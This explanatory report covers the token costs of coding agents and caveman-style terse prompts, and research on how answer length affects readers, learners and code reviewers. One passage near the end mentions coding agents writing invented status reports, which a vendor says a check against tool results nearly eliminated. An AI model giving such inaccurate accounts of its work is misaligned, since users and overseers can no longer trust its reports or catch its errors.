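Providers charge different rates for new input, cached input and output. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 per million tokens of new input, $0.20 for cached input and $40 for output. Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* explains that output costs the most because each output token occupies the hardware for much longer than an input token. A model writes output one token at a time, so a 200-token response takes 200 runs of the model.

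The table shows the cost of two illustrative cases, a short chat turn and a coding agent session. It leaves out the charge for writing to the cache.

| Type of token | Price per million | Chat turn | Cost | Agent session | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input | $8 | 1,000 | $0.008 | 200,000 | $1.60 |
| Cached input | $0.20 | 0 | $0 | 5,000,000 | $1.00 |
| Output | $40 | 600 | $0.024 | 40,000 | $1.60 |
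| Total | | | $0.032 | | $4.20 |

Halving the chat reply saves $0.012, or 37.5% of the price. If 5,000 of the agent's 40,000 output tokens are prose for the user, and the rest are reasoning, code and tool calls, halving the prose saves $0.10, or about 2.4%. Halving the rest would save $0.70, or 17%, but much of that text is the work itself.

Caching affects the cost far more than the length of the prose does. Without caching, the provider would charge the full input price for everything the agent read, and the session would cost $43.20. Course slides from UT Austin put the cost of an actual coding run at $22.97 with caching and $130.68 without it. But cached input expires after a pause, and a customer who changes the model or effort setting mid-session also loses it. Reading a history of 150,000 tokens at the next call would then cost $1.20 instead of $0.03. One such interruption costs about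 twelve times what halving the prose saves.

### Rereading and delay

Text in the history keeps costing money after the model has written it. It counts as new input at the next call and as cached input at every call after that. With n later calls, the full price of an output token, in dollars per million, is

40 + 8 + 0.20 · (n − 1)

An agent that makes 50 calls while its history grows evenly to 200,000 tokens reads about 5 million cached tokens, as in the example. A note written midway through that session is reread in the 25 calls after it, so its tokens cost $52.80 per million instead of $40. At that price, halving the prose saves 3.1% of the bill rather than 2.4%.

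Files and command output aren't billed at the output price, but they are often much longer than the agent's notes. Anthropic gives the example of a test program that prints 400 passing tests, one per line. If that output is 6,000 tokens long and the agent makes 50 more calls, it adds about $0.11 to the bill, roughly what halving the prose would save.

Long outputs also take time. At an assumed speed of 50 tokens per second, a 600-token reply takes 12 seconds. Anthropic sells a fast mode for Fable 5.2 that is up to 2.5 times as fast and costs twice as much per token. For the chat turn, it would save about 7 seconds and add $0.032, which is worthwhile only for a customer who values waiting time at $16 an hour or more. Halving the reply would save 6 seconds and lower the price. In the agent session, halving the prose would save 50 seconds out of more than 13 minutes of writing.

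### Where coding agents spend their tokens

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models in the same harness on the 500 real tasks in SWE-bench Verified, four times each. The models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-Coder.

An average task took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code, and 3,500 times as many as a single coding question. Most of the extra tokens were input. The researchers divided each Sonnet 4.5 attempt into five phases, from setup to final summary, and cached input was the largest item in every phase, in both tokens and dollars.

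When one model attempted the same task four times, the most expensive attempt cost, on average, about twice as much as the cheapest. In extreme cases, one attempt used 30 times as many tokens as another.

Spending more did not reliably produce better work. Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four attempts at a task by cost. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest attempt to the second cheapest, then levelled off, and often peaked at an intermediate cost. Expensive attempts contained many more repeated views and edits of the same file.

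Differences in task difficulty can't explain this result, because it compares attempts at the same task. But an agent that makes an early mistake may use many tokens trying to recover, so high token use may be a symptom of failure rather than its cause. The result therefore doesn't show that developers could stop long attempts early without losing accuracy.

Some models consistently used more tokens than others. Kimi-K2 and Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. The models ranked similarly by token use on the 230 tasks that all of them solved and the 100 that none of them solved, so the difference seems to come from how the models work through tasks rather than from some models taking on harder ones. Failure also increased token use more for some models. GPT-5 used less than half a million more tokens on the unsolved tasks than on the solved ones, while Kimi-K2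 used about 2 million more.

Neither people nor agents predicted token use well. Experts' estimates of how long each task would take a programmer had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with token use. About 7% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour.

The researchers also had each agent inspect the project and estimate its own token use before starting. The highest correlation with actual use was 0.39, for Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, so those estimates accounted for about 15% of the variation. Every model tended to underestimate its use, especially of input tokens. Making the estimate cost about a third as much as doing the task for Sonnet 4.5, and more than twice as much for Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

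### How the task description changes the bill

Customers can control what they ask for, even though they can't control the variation between attempts. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) tested one model, Kimi K3, on five SWE-bench Verified tasks, each described in twelve ways. The model attempted each description 15 times at each of three effort settings, for a total of 2,700 runs.

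The full description had eight sections, including a user story (a short account of who needs the change and why), formal requirements, and examples of correct behaviour. Reducing it to a heading and the user story removed about 550 tokens from the prompt but raised the cost by 29.7% and the number of turns by 16.4%. The agent presumably had to work out the missing information for itself.

Cost rose by 13% to 115%, depending on the task. The average increase is uncertain because there were only five tasks, and its 90% interval runs from 5% to 59%. Leaving out a single section usually made little difference, though omitting the concrete examples added 7% to the number of turns.

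A description didn't have to be well organized to be cheap. At low effort, the raw output of the failing tests was the cheapest description on four of the five tasks, excluding a version that contained the solution. But on one task at that effort level, it led to a correct solution only 47% of the time.

The effort setting had a larger effect than the description. Average cost rose from $0.12 per run at low effort to $0.56 at maximum. Four of the tasks had success rates of 98% or more across all settings, so most of the extra spending on them did not improve results. Harder tasks might have given a different result.

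No description made costs more predictable. The costs of repeated runs of the same description at the same effort typically differed from their average by a factof about 1.34 in either direction. A trial run still helped with budgeting, because estimates of the cost of a task's other descriptions and effort settings had a median error of 36% when based on one $0.11 run of that task, compared with 161% when based only on other tasks.

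The two studies differ on which tokens cost the most. In Smékal's runs, output made up 2.7% of the tokens and 51.1% of the cost. In the other study, cached input was the largest cost for Sonnet 4.5. The studies used different models, harnesses and prices, and a model that reasons at length will have higher output costs. Prices alone can change output's share of the cost. Smékal's figures imply that an output token cost about 50 times as much as a cached one. On Fable 5.2 it costs 200 times as much, and with the same mix of tokens, output would make up almost 70% of the cost.

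### The caveman prompt

Caveman, a free add-on for coding agents, shows the difference between shortening prose and lowering a bill. It began as a joke in April 2026 and instructs the model to drop articles, pleasantries and hedges but leave code, commands and error messages unchanged. Its developer, Julius Brussee, advertised a 65% reduction in output tokens.

That figure comes from ten programming questions put to Claude Sonnet 4. According to pantheon-org's *juliusbrussee-caveman*, an analysis of the project's code and tests, the average answer shrank from 1,214 tokens to 294. Total tokens fell by 76%, while the ten percentage savings averaged 65%, which probably explains why the project has advertised both 75% and 65%. The smallest saving, 22%, was on a request to rewrite code.

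Those answers came from a model that was not told to be brief, which is a weak comparison because a user can ask for a short answer. The project later tested a model that was asked to be brief. The November figures are the project's own. The April figures come from *Caveman Token Cost Analysis* (apnea, 2026), which counted the tokens in the project's stored answers. Each column gives the total for ten questions.

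| Instruction | Claude Opus 4.6, April | Claude Opus 5.5, November |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,948 | 6,983 |
| "Answer concisely." | 2,045 | 4,334 |
| Caveman | 1,026 | 4,119 |
| Ultracave, a stricter version | not tested | 2,693 |

In April, caveman halved the output compared with the plain request. In November, it saved only 5% of the total, or 3% on the median question, because the plain request alone had removed 38%. Ultracave still saved 38% more than the plain request. Ten questions are too few for precise estimates, and the caveman rules also changed between the tests. The April test did not check whether the short answers were as good as the long ones.

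The rules take up about 1,160 input tokens, which cost $0.009 on first reading at Fable 5.2's prices. In the November test, caveman saved about 21 output tokens per answer compared with the plain request, worth less than a tenth of a cent. Even if the rules are cached after the first reply, it would take about 15 replies for the savings to cover the cost of the rules.

Short answers can save a lot of money when the answer accounts for most of the cost. *CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) tested terse answers on five sets of mathematics, science and general questions. GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 became 1.4 to 2.4 times cheaper on average. The comparison favours terse answers because the ordinary prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning in full sentences.

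GPT-5.4 became cheaper on only two of the five sets, because most of its output was hidden reasoning. If the model in the first example also wrote 2,000 reasoning tokens, the chat turn would cost $0.112, and halving the visible reply would save 11% instead of 37.5%.

When Adeyemi and colleagues removed words such as articles and prepositions from the prompt, GPT-5.4 received about 15 fewer input tokens but wrote 18 more output tokens, and the cost rose by 15%.

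Caveman saves coding agents much less than the advertised 65% of tokens. *Does Speaking to Agents Like Cavemen Really Save 65% of Tokens?* (JetBrains, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 on 86 tasks in Claude Code, with and without caveman. Over the 82 usable pairs, caveman reduced output by 8.5%, from 592,000 tokens to 542,000. There was no measurable loss of quality, since scores were the same on 64 tasks, higher with caveman on eight and lower on ten.

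The total bill was nevertheless higher with caveman, at $40.60 compared with $36.39. One task accounts for the whole difference. It cost $8.29 with caveman and $0.33 without, though in an earlier run the same task had been unusually expensive without caveman. Excluding that task, the bill was about 10% lower with caveman. Since output is only part of the bill and fell by 8.5%, some of that saving probably came from fewer steps or from chance.

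Other tests also found modest savings. ncvgl's *I Tested The Viral Caveman Prompt On 100 Coding Tasks* measured a 14% saving with Claude Haiku 4.5, but caveman increased token use on about a third of the tasks. codepointer's *Cutting LLM Token Costs with rtk, headroom, and caveman* replayed one developer's past Claude Code sessions, which contained 614 million tokens, and found that caveman and two other token savers together cut the cost by 3.7%.

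### Shortening what agents read and write

Some tools shorten the command output that an agent reads, which often takes up more of the history than the agent's own prose. This can backfire if the agent needs the missing text. GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* describes a test of one such tool, RTK, with the company's Copilot agent. The agent sometimes reopened the full output or ran the command again, and on average tasks took longer and used more tokens. JetBrains measured an increase of 7.6% with the same tool, which was advertised as saving 60–90%.

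GitHub had more success removing text that the agent did not need. Copilot had been adding a number to every line of every file it read, although its editing tools no longer used the numbers. Removing them lowered average daily cost per user by about 3%. GitHub saved another 2.3% by sending the results of background jobs directly to the agent, so that it did not need an extra turn to request them.

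Encouraging agents to write less code can also lower costs. In JetBrains' *Ponytail Skill for Claude Code* (2026), an add-on that does this reduced the amount of code by 15% and the cost by 10.3% over 80 paired tasks.

### How companies responded in 2026

In early 2026, some companies encouraged their staff to use as many tokens as possible, which became known as "tokenmaxxing". According to SemiAnalysis, Meta's employees used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and some ran agents for hours just to climb an internal ranking.

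By summer, many companies were trying to limit AI use. Uber exceeded its AI budget and capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month for each coding tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). Constantin reported in *Tokenminimizing* (2026) that Meta and AT&T had also introduced caps and that Amazon had scrapped its usage ranking. Microsoft cancelled most of its Claude Code licences, partly because of cost, according to Axios's *AI sticker shock hits corporate America* (2026).

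*Workplaces look for cheaper AI as 'tokenmaxxing' fades as a corporate fad* (O'Brien, 2026) cites a Bain consultant who said token costs at large clients had been doubling almost every other month. At $200 per developer per month, a company with 20,000 developers pays $4 million a month. Companies began sending easy requests to cheaper models, and some switched to cheaper open models from China. Others adopted caveman, as 404 Media's *Companies Are Making Claude and Codex Talk Like Cavemen* describes, though it probably did little to reduce their coding bills.

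*‘AI’s price tag is starting to shape its path through the enterprise’* (Kelly, October 2026) reported that 89% of organizations surveyed by Cloudera had scaled back or redesigned their AI plans because of token costs. Cloudera sells data and AI software, and "redesigned" could include small changes.

These rising bills are not good evidence that models became wordier, because a company's bill also doubles if twice as many employees use an agent or if each employee gives it twice as much work.

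## Do readers do better with short or explanatory answers?

Readers probably do best with answers that cover only what they need but explain it fully. In experiments, longer explanations have made people more confident in an answer without helping them judge whether it was right. Very terse answers also cause problems, especially when the reader didn't see the work behind them. Few studies vary only length, so much of the practical advice depends on indirect evidence.

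### The reader's time

Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute. At about that speed, 600 extra words take two and a half minutes to read, which costs $2.50 if the reader's time is worth $60 an hour. That is nearly 80 times the cost of generating them with Claude Fable 5.2, which is about $0.03 (roughly 800 tokens at $40 per million output tokens).

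For coding agents, the user's reading time can cost far more than the tokens. In the earlier example of a $4.20 session, halving the agent's prose saved only $0.10 in tokens. But the 5,000 tokens of prose are about 3,750 words, which take more than 15 minutes to read, so halving them would save almost $8 of time for a user who reads everything. Most users presumably skip some of the prose, which makes the saving smaller. But technical text may take longer than average to read, since Brysbaert attributes the slower reading of non-fiction to its longer words.

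Extra text can still save the reader time overall. Suppose 600 words of reasons and warnings take 2.5 minutes to read and reduce the reader's chance of making a mistake that takes an hour to repair. They save time on average if they lower that chance by more than 2.5/60, or about four percentage points. So it matters a great deal whether longer answers help people avoid mistakes.

### Confidence and error detection

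Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how explanations affect people's trust in an answer in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. In the part of the study that varied length, 179 people in the United States each saw a language model's answers to 40 trivia or multiple-choice questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. The briefest version was about nine words, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]".

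People were most confident after long explanations, less confident after short ones, and least confident after the bare statement. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They rated a correct answer as more likely to be right than an incorrect one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with bare statements, compared with 50% for guessing.

Most participants lacked expertise in the subjects, so they had little chance of checking the reasoning. The team chose a set of questions that included many uncertain cases, and the models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) answered only 50% to 63% of the questions correctly. An expert who can spot a false step might gain more from a long explanation.

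The design also made the expressions of certainty unreliable, since an answer could begin with "I am sure" even when the model's internal confidence was low. When Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording to that confidence, people judged the answers more accurately. A brief statement of uncertainty can therefore be more useful than a long explanation. Training for brevity may remove such statements, as Lamparth and colleagues' experiment with a length penalty suggests.

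*Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment with 407 people, offers a partial counterexample. Answers with added context were about 21 words longer than the others (roughly 119 words versus 98), but length did not predict how much people's confidence changed. The 21-word difference may be too small to matter, since the long explanations in the earlier study were 40 to 81 words longer than the short ones.

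One small experiment suggests that people catch the most errors in answers of medium length. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 24 professionals 15 critical-thinking questions with answers from GPT-5. The answers ranged from 42 to 150 words, and each contained step-by-step reasoning and a yes-or-no conclusion. The researchers had reversed the conclusion in seven of the answers. Participants judged whether each answer was correct, and the researchers used a statistical model to estimate how often they were right.

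| Answer from the model | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 25% | 54% | 31% |
| Correct | 71% | 81% | 80% |

This is weak evidence for an ideal length. Each question came with an answer of just one length, so there were only two or three wrong answers of each length, seven in total. The errors in the medium-length ones may have been easier to spot. The estimates are also imprecise, with a 95% interval of 36% to 71% for the medium-length wrong answers.

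The low detection rates are more striking than the differences between lengths. In the wrong answers, the reasoning was intact and contradicted the conclusion, so it could help participants catch the error only if they compared the two. They missed about half or more of the errors at every length. Friedman and colleagues observed that people often trusted the reasoning and then deferred to the conclusion.

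### Explanations for learning

Longer replies do not seem to help students who are already confused, even though students need to understand an answer as well as trust it, which is a better reason for writing more. In *Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions*, Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues (2026) analysed conversations between undergraduates and a tutor based on GPT-4o mini. They found 1,718 moments when a student repeated a question or remained stuck, and looked at the student's first message after the tutor's reply.

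The replies averaged 442 words, or nearly two minutes of reading. Each additional 100 words was associated with 20% lower odds that the student showed understanding in the next message and 10% higher odds of renewed confusion. Students showed understanding after 16.2% of the replies in the shortest quarter and 6.1% of those in the longest. Replies with a concrete example, analogy or comparison had about twice the odds of being followed by understanding, even after adjusting for length, but only 90 replies contained one.

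These figures don't show that shorter replies would have taught more. A difficult problem can both lead to a longer reply and leave the student confused. The measure of understanding also counts students who moved on to a new topic as having understood, though some of them may have given up. None of the students took a test on what they had learned from the reply.

A randomized experiment offers some support for concise explanations. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) taught people to choose the most informative test for finding a fault in an electrical circuit, which is the one that rules out about half of the possible locations. One group learned from practice and feedback alone, another also received explanations written by language models, and a third received short explanations written by experts. All of them then solved 15 problems about circuits, water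 pipes and ordered lists.

Among the 144 people in the analysis, the groups did not differ significantly on any type of problem. The researchers then looked separately at the 56 people who had done best on the first problem. For them, the experts' explanations clearly improved performance on circuits, while the longer, model-written ones were no better than practice alone. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and it averages fewer than 20 people per condition, so it needs to be repeated. The experts also concentrated on the central decision rule, so length may not be the only reason their explanations worked better.

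The language models that judged the explanations had rated the model-written ones highly. Their criteria included depth and level of detail, which probably favoured fuller text. Added material also raised scores from reward models and checklists in the earlier examples, but here the ratings did not predict what people learned. Training on such ratings could therefore make explanations longer without making them more instructive.

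How much explanation helps also depends on what the reader already knows. Guidance that helps beginners can become useless or even harmful as they gain knowledge, which education researchers call the "expertise reversal effect". *Evaluating and Optimizing Educational Content with Large Language Model Judgments* (2024) summarizes an older experiment in which some people studied worked geometry problems and others practised solving them. Beginners who studied the worked examples did significantly better on a later test than those who practised, but the method made no significant difference for more knowledgeable learners.

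In that experiment, the benefit disappeared but didn't turn into harm, and the comparison was between teaching methods rather than answer lengths. Still, the usual explanation also applies to chat. Beginners need the intermediate steps, while experts have to read them, match them against what they already know and find the one new point.

A model often doesn't know which kind of reader it has, but it can give a brief explanation first and let the reader ask for more. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) gives this approach limited support. It found that people who had longer conversations with a language model tended to learn more, but mainly if they reflected more. The result concerns the length of conversations, not of single answers, and less reflective readers may not ask the questions that would help them.

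### How terse text fails

Short text saves time only if the reader can supply what the writer left out. This is especially hard after a coding agent has worked for hours. The agent's history contains files it read, approaches it abandoned and names it invented. The user has seen little or none of this, so a summary that would make sense in the agent's own notes can be unintelligible to the user.

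Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, a guide for developers, describes this problem. After many tool calls, the model can write dense shorthand with chains of arrows, go into deep technical detail, and refer to thinking the user never saw. The guide says Fable 5 can also write too much, for example by surveying options it will not pursue. A simple word limit, like the one Anthropic briefly put into Claude Code, addresses only the second problem and may worsen the first.

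Under Anthropic's suggested instructions, the model should instead keep a message short by leaving out details that would not change what the reader does next. It should not shorten the remaining sentences into fragments. The first sentence should give what happened or what the model found. After a long task, the model should then explain the one or two things it needs from the user, treating each as new to them.

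In the instructions, Anthropic also asks for complete sentences, ordinary terms and a plain description of every file mentioned in the final message. Its rule for that message is "If you have to choose between short and clear, choose clear." Shorthand is acceptable between tool calls, where the model is writing mostly for itself.

This guidance comes from a vendor, Anthropic, which reports no test of whether people understand these messages better or decide faster. A short, clear and well-organized report can also be false. Anthropic says another instruction, to check every progress claim against the result of a tool call, nearly eliminated invented status reports in its testing, but it gives no figures.

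Text written in complete sentences can still be unclear. The developer's blog slhck.info quotes an example from Claude: "Cap the study-lifecycle handlers so a hung study can't wedge the deep-link". The sentence has a verb and all its articles, but an outsider cannot tell what change it describes. The blog also describes revised reports that Claude wrote as if everyone had read the previous version. They opened with a table of changes and marked some findings "Retracted", which means nothing to a new reader.

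The blogger suspects that reinforcement learning is partly responsible, because models train heavily on edits to code, where it makes sense to describe only what changed. The blog doesn't test this guess and reports only one person's experience. The problem could equally come from the earlier version still being in the model's context.

Prose with little jargon can also be hard to read. Anthropic's *Prompting per Claude Fable 5.1*, the Italian edition of its guide to the next model, says that Fable 5.1 uses few stock phrases and little unexplained jargon, but that its writing is sometimes denser than Fable 5's, with longer sentences and fewer paragraph breaks. Anthropic recommends an instruction against "mannered prose", which it defines as metaphor and flourish in place of direct statement. For work that a person follows closely, it also suggests asking for a closing recap that makes sense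 on its own. This guidance, too, comes without published tests on readers.

### One status report, written three ways

An invented example shows the difference between compressing and selecting. An online shop has sometimes charged customers twice, and its owner asks an agent to fix the problem overnight. A padded report might read:

> Customers were charged twice because the shop sends the payment request again when the payment provider takes more than ten seconds to answer. I gave each order a unique number so the provider can recognize and refuse a repeat. All 212 tests pass on the provider's test system, but it may be worth trying a real payment too. I also found 43 customers with two charges.

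A compressed report keeps many of the same facts but strips the sentences:

> Dup charges: 10s timeout → retry → 2nd capture. Went with option B (idem key). 212 green, sandbox. 43 hist. doubles, refunds TBD. Live check open, see earlier caveat.

A selective report leaves out most of the investigation and explains the rest:

> The fix for the double charges is ready, but I have tried it only on the payment provider's test system. The shop was repeating a payment request whenever the provider took more than ten seconds to answer. Each order now carries a number that lets the provider refuse the repeat. Should I test the fix with one real payment before releasing it? Should I refund the 43 customers the shop has already charged twice?

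The reading times below assume 238 words per minute.

| What the owner wants to know | Padded (152 words, 38 seconds) | Compressed (27 words, 7 seconds) | Selective (82 words, 21 seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the fix ready? | Yes, but the answer comes in the seventh sentence | Probably, if "green" means finished | Yes, except for a test with a real payment |
| Is it safe to release today? | The owner has to connect two separate remarks | Unclear without the "earlier caveat" | There is a known gap and a way to close it |
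| Does anyone need a refund? | The owner has to infer it | Perhaps, but it is unclear who decides | The agent asks directly |
| Which causes did the agent rule out? | Double clicks and a database fault | No answer | No answer |

The compressed report saves 14 seconds compared with the selective one. If the owner spends a minute asking what "option B" was, that cancels the saving from four such reports. But the compressed version may be enough for an engineer who has followed the work all night.

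Selecting which details to report also has drawbacks, as the last row of the table shows. A programmer who takes over the shop next month may want to know that double clicks were not the cause. The agent could record this in a file so that the owner doesn't have to read it. The agent also has to guess which details matter, and a wrong guess is hard to notice because the owner can't ask about a problem left out of the report.

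The example illustrates the advice but isn't evidence that it works. To test it properly, researchers would give each version to different people and record how long each person took and what they decided.

### Approving without reading

A long answer can waste readers' time, and they may also skip the part that matters. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) used webcams and mouse movements to track how 59 online workers read language models' answers about topics from Wikipedia. On average, the workers paid the most attention to the early part of an answer, and they spent a larger share of their time near the beginning when the answer was longer. Some hardly read the answer at all, even though they knew the researchers were recording them and had passed checks that removed the least attentive participants.

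Webcams track gaze only roughly, and people paid to read for a study may read differently at work. Even so, the finding supports Anthropic's advice to put the outcome first. In the padded report, the double-charged customers and the lack of a test with a real payment come near the end, where a reader may not reach them.

The Daily Claude (2026), an independent newsletter, warned in August that anyone who skims an agent's output is approving it without reviewing it. It drew on Reddit threads, including complaints about Claude Opus 5's prose. The popularity of those threads shows that many people recognize the problem, but not how often they approve work unread or what harm follows.

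Surveys and company records are better evidence that people approve things without close attention, though they do not isolate the effect of length. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a command, without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than others, so knowing the risk is apparently not enough to prevent it. The data are self-reported, the sample does not represent all developers, and permission requests are usually short.

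*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that set out to double its output with AI. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that someone normally reviews before they are accepted. The number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled, and human reviewers increasingly approved them without comment. The rates of reversed changes and later fixes stayed flat.

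A reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, and the flat rates do not indicate that quality fell. Automated reviewers had also taken over much of the work and may have caught some faults. The extra load came from the amount of code, not from wordy explanations, so a shorter summary would not have removed the need to read the changes.

Other findings are mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites one study in which many AI-generated pull requests received no review, and another in which human reviewers needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Both can be true if people ignore some changes and struggle with others. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking experiment, reviewers spent more time on code when it was labeled as written by a language model, but their scrutiny did not change. They reviewed only four short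 files, in sessions of at most ten minutes, so the experiment cannot show what happens after hours of review.

Developers say that reading AI-generated code is exhausting. One quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) felt more drained after a few hours of it than after twice as long writing code. Others said that polished code makes reviewers less alert. They also complained that AI-written code often arrives without the reasons behind it and that there is no one to ask. So removing explanations could make reviewing harder if they stated the purpose of a change.

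### What a reviewer can use

An explanation is most valuable to a reviewer if it identifies something to check. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) compared language models that gave only a verdict on a program with models that also gave an explanation and proposed a fix. The models that gave only a verdict accepted 1.0% of the faulty programs and the others accepted 0.8%, so the explanations hardly changed how many faults the models caught. But when a model correctly rejected a program, other models judged that its explanation nearly always identified the fault.

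A developer who receives only "reject" has to find the fault or trust the verdict. An explanation lets the developer go straight to the suspicious line and makes a false alarm easier to dismiss. False alarms are common enough for this to matter. Reviewers that explained and proposed fixes wrongly rejected 16.0% of the correct programs in a specially checked set. Asking for an explanation without a fix lowered this to 14.0%. The experiment did not time people, so it doesn't show whether the explanations save more time than they take to read.

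Structure may also matter, but the available data cannot separate its effect from other differences. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) compared the descriptions that five coding agents wrote for their pull requests. OpenAI's Codex often used headings and lists, while GitHub's Copilot wrote a lot of text with many code samples. Projects accepted the agents' changes at considerably different rates, but the agents also wrote different code for different tasks, so the descriptions may have had little effect on acceptance.

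### Which answer suits which reader

The evidence doesn't support a single ideal length, but it does give some guidance on what to include.

| Reader and task | Suitable answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who wants a fact or a command | The answer, with any serious doubt or danger | Reading time; experiments on stated uncertainty |
| Someone who cannot check a recommendation | The recommendation, the main reason and how certain it is | Experiments with older models |
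| A beginner who wants to learn | The necessary steps and a concrete example | Education research; correlations from tutoring |
| An expert in the subject | The result or rule, without familiar background | Education research; one small unplanned comparison |
| A user returning to a long agent task | The outcome and the decisions needed, in full sentences | Vendor guidance; eye tracking in chat |
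| A code reviewer | The purpose of the change, the risks and where to look | Developers' opinions; tests without timed readers |

When the reader is unknown, a sensible default is to give a short answer and add detail on request. Claude Code has offered a setting like this, called Concise, since August 2026. This approach works best for people who can tell what is missing. Beginners and users who didn't see the work often can't, so the first answer should include any information whose omission could cause harm.
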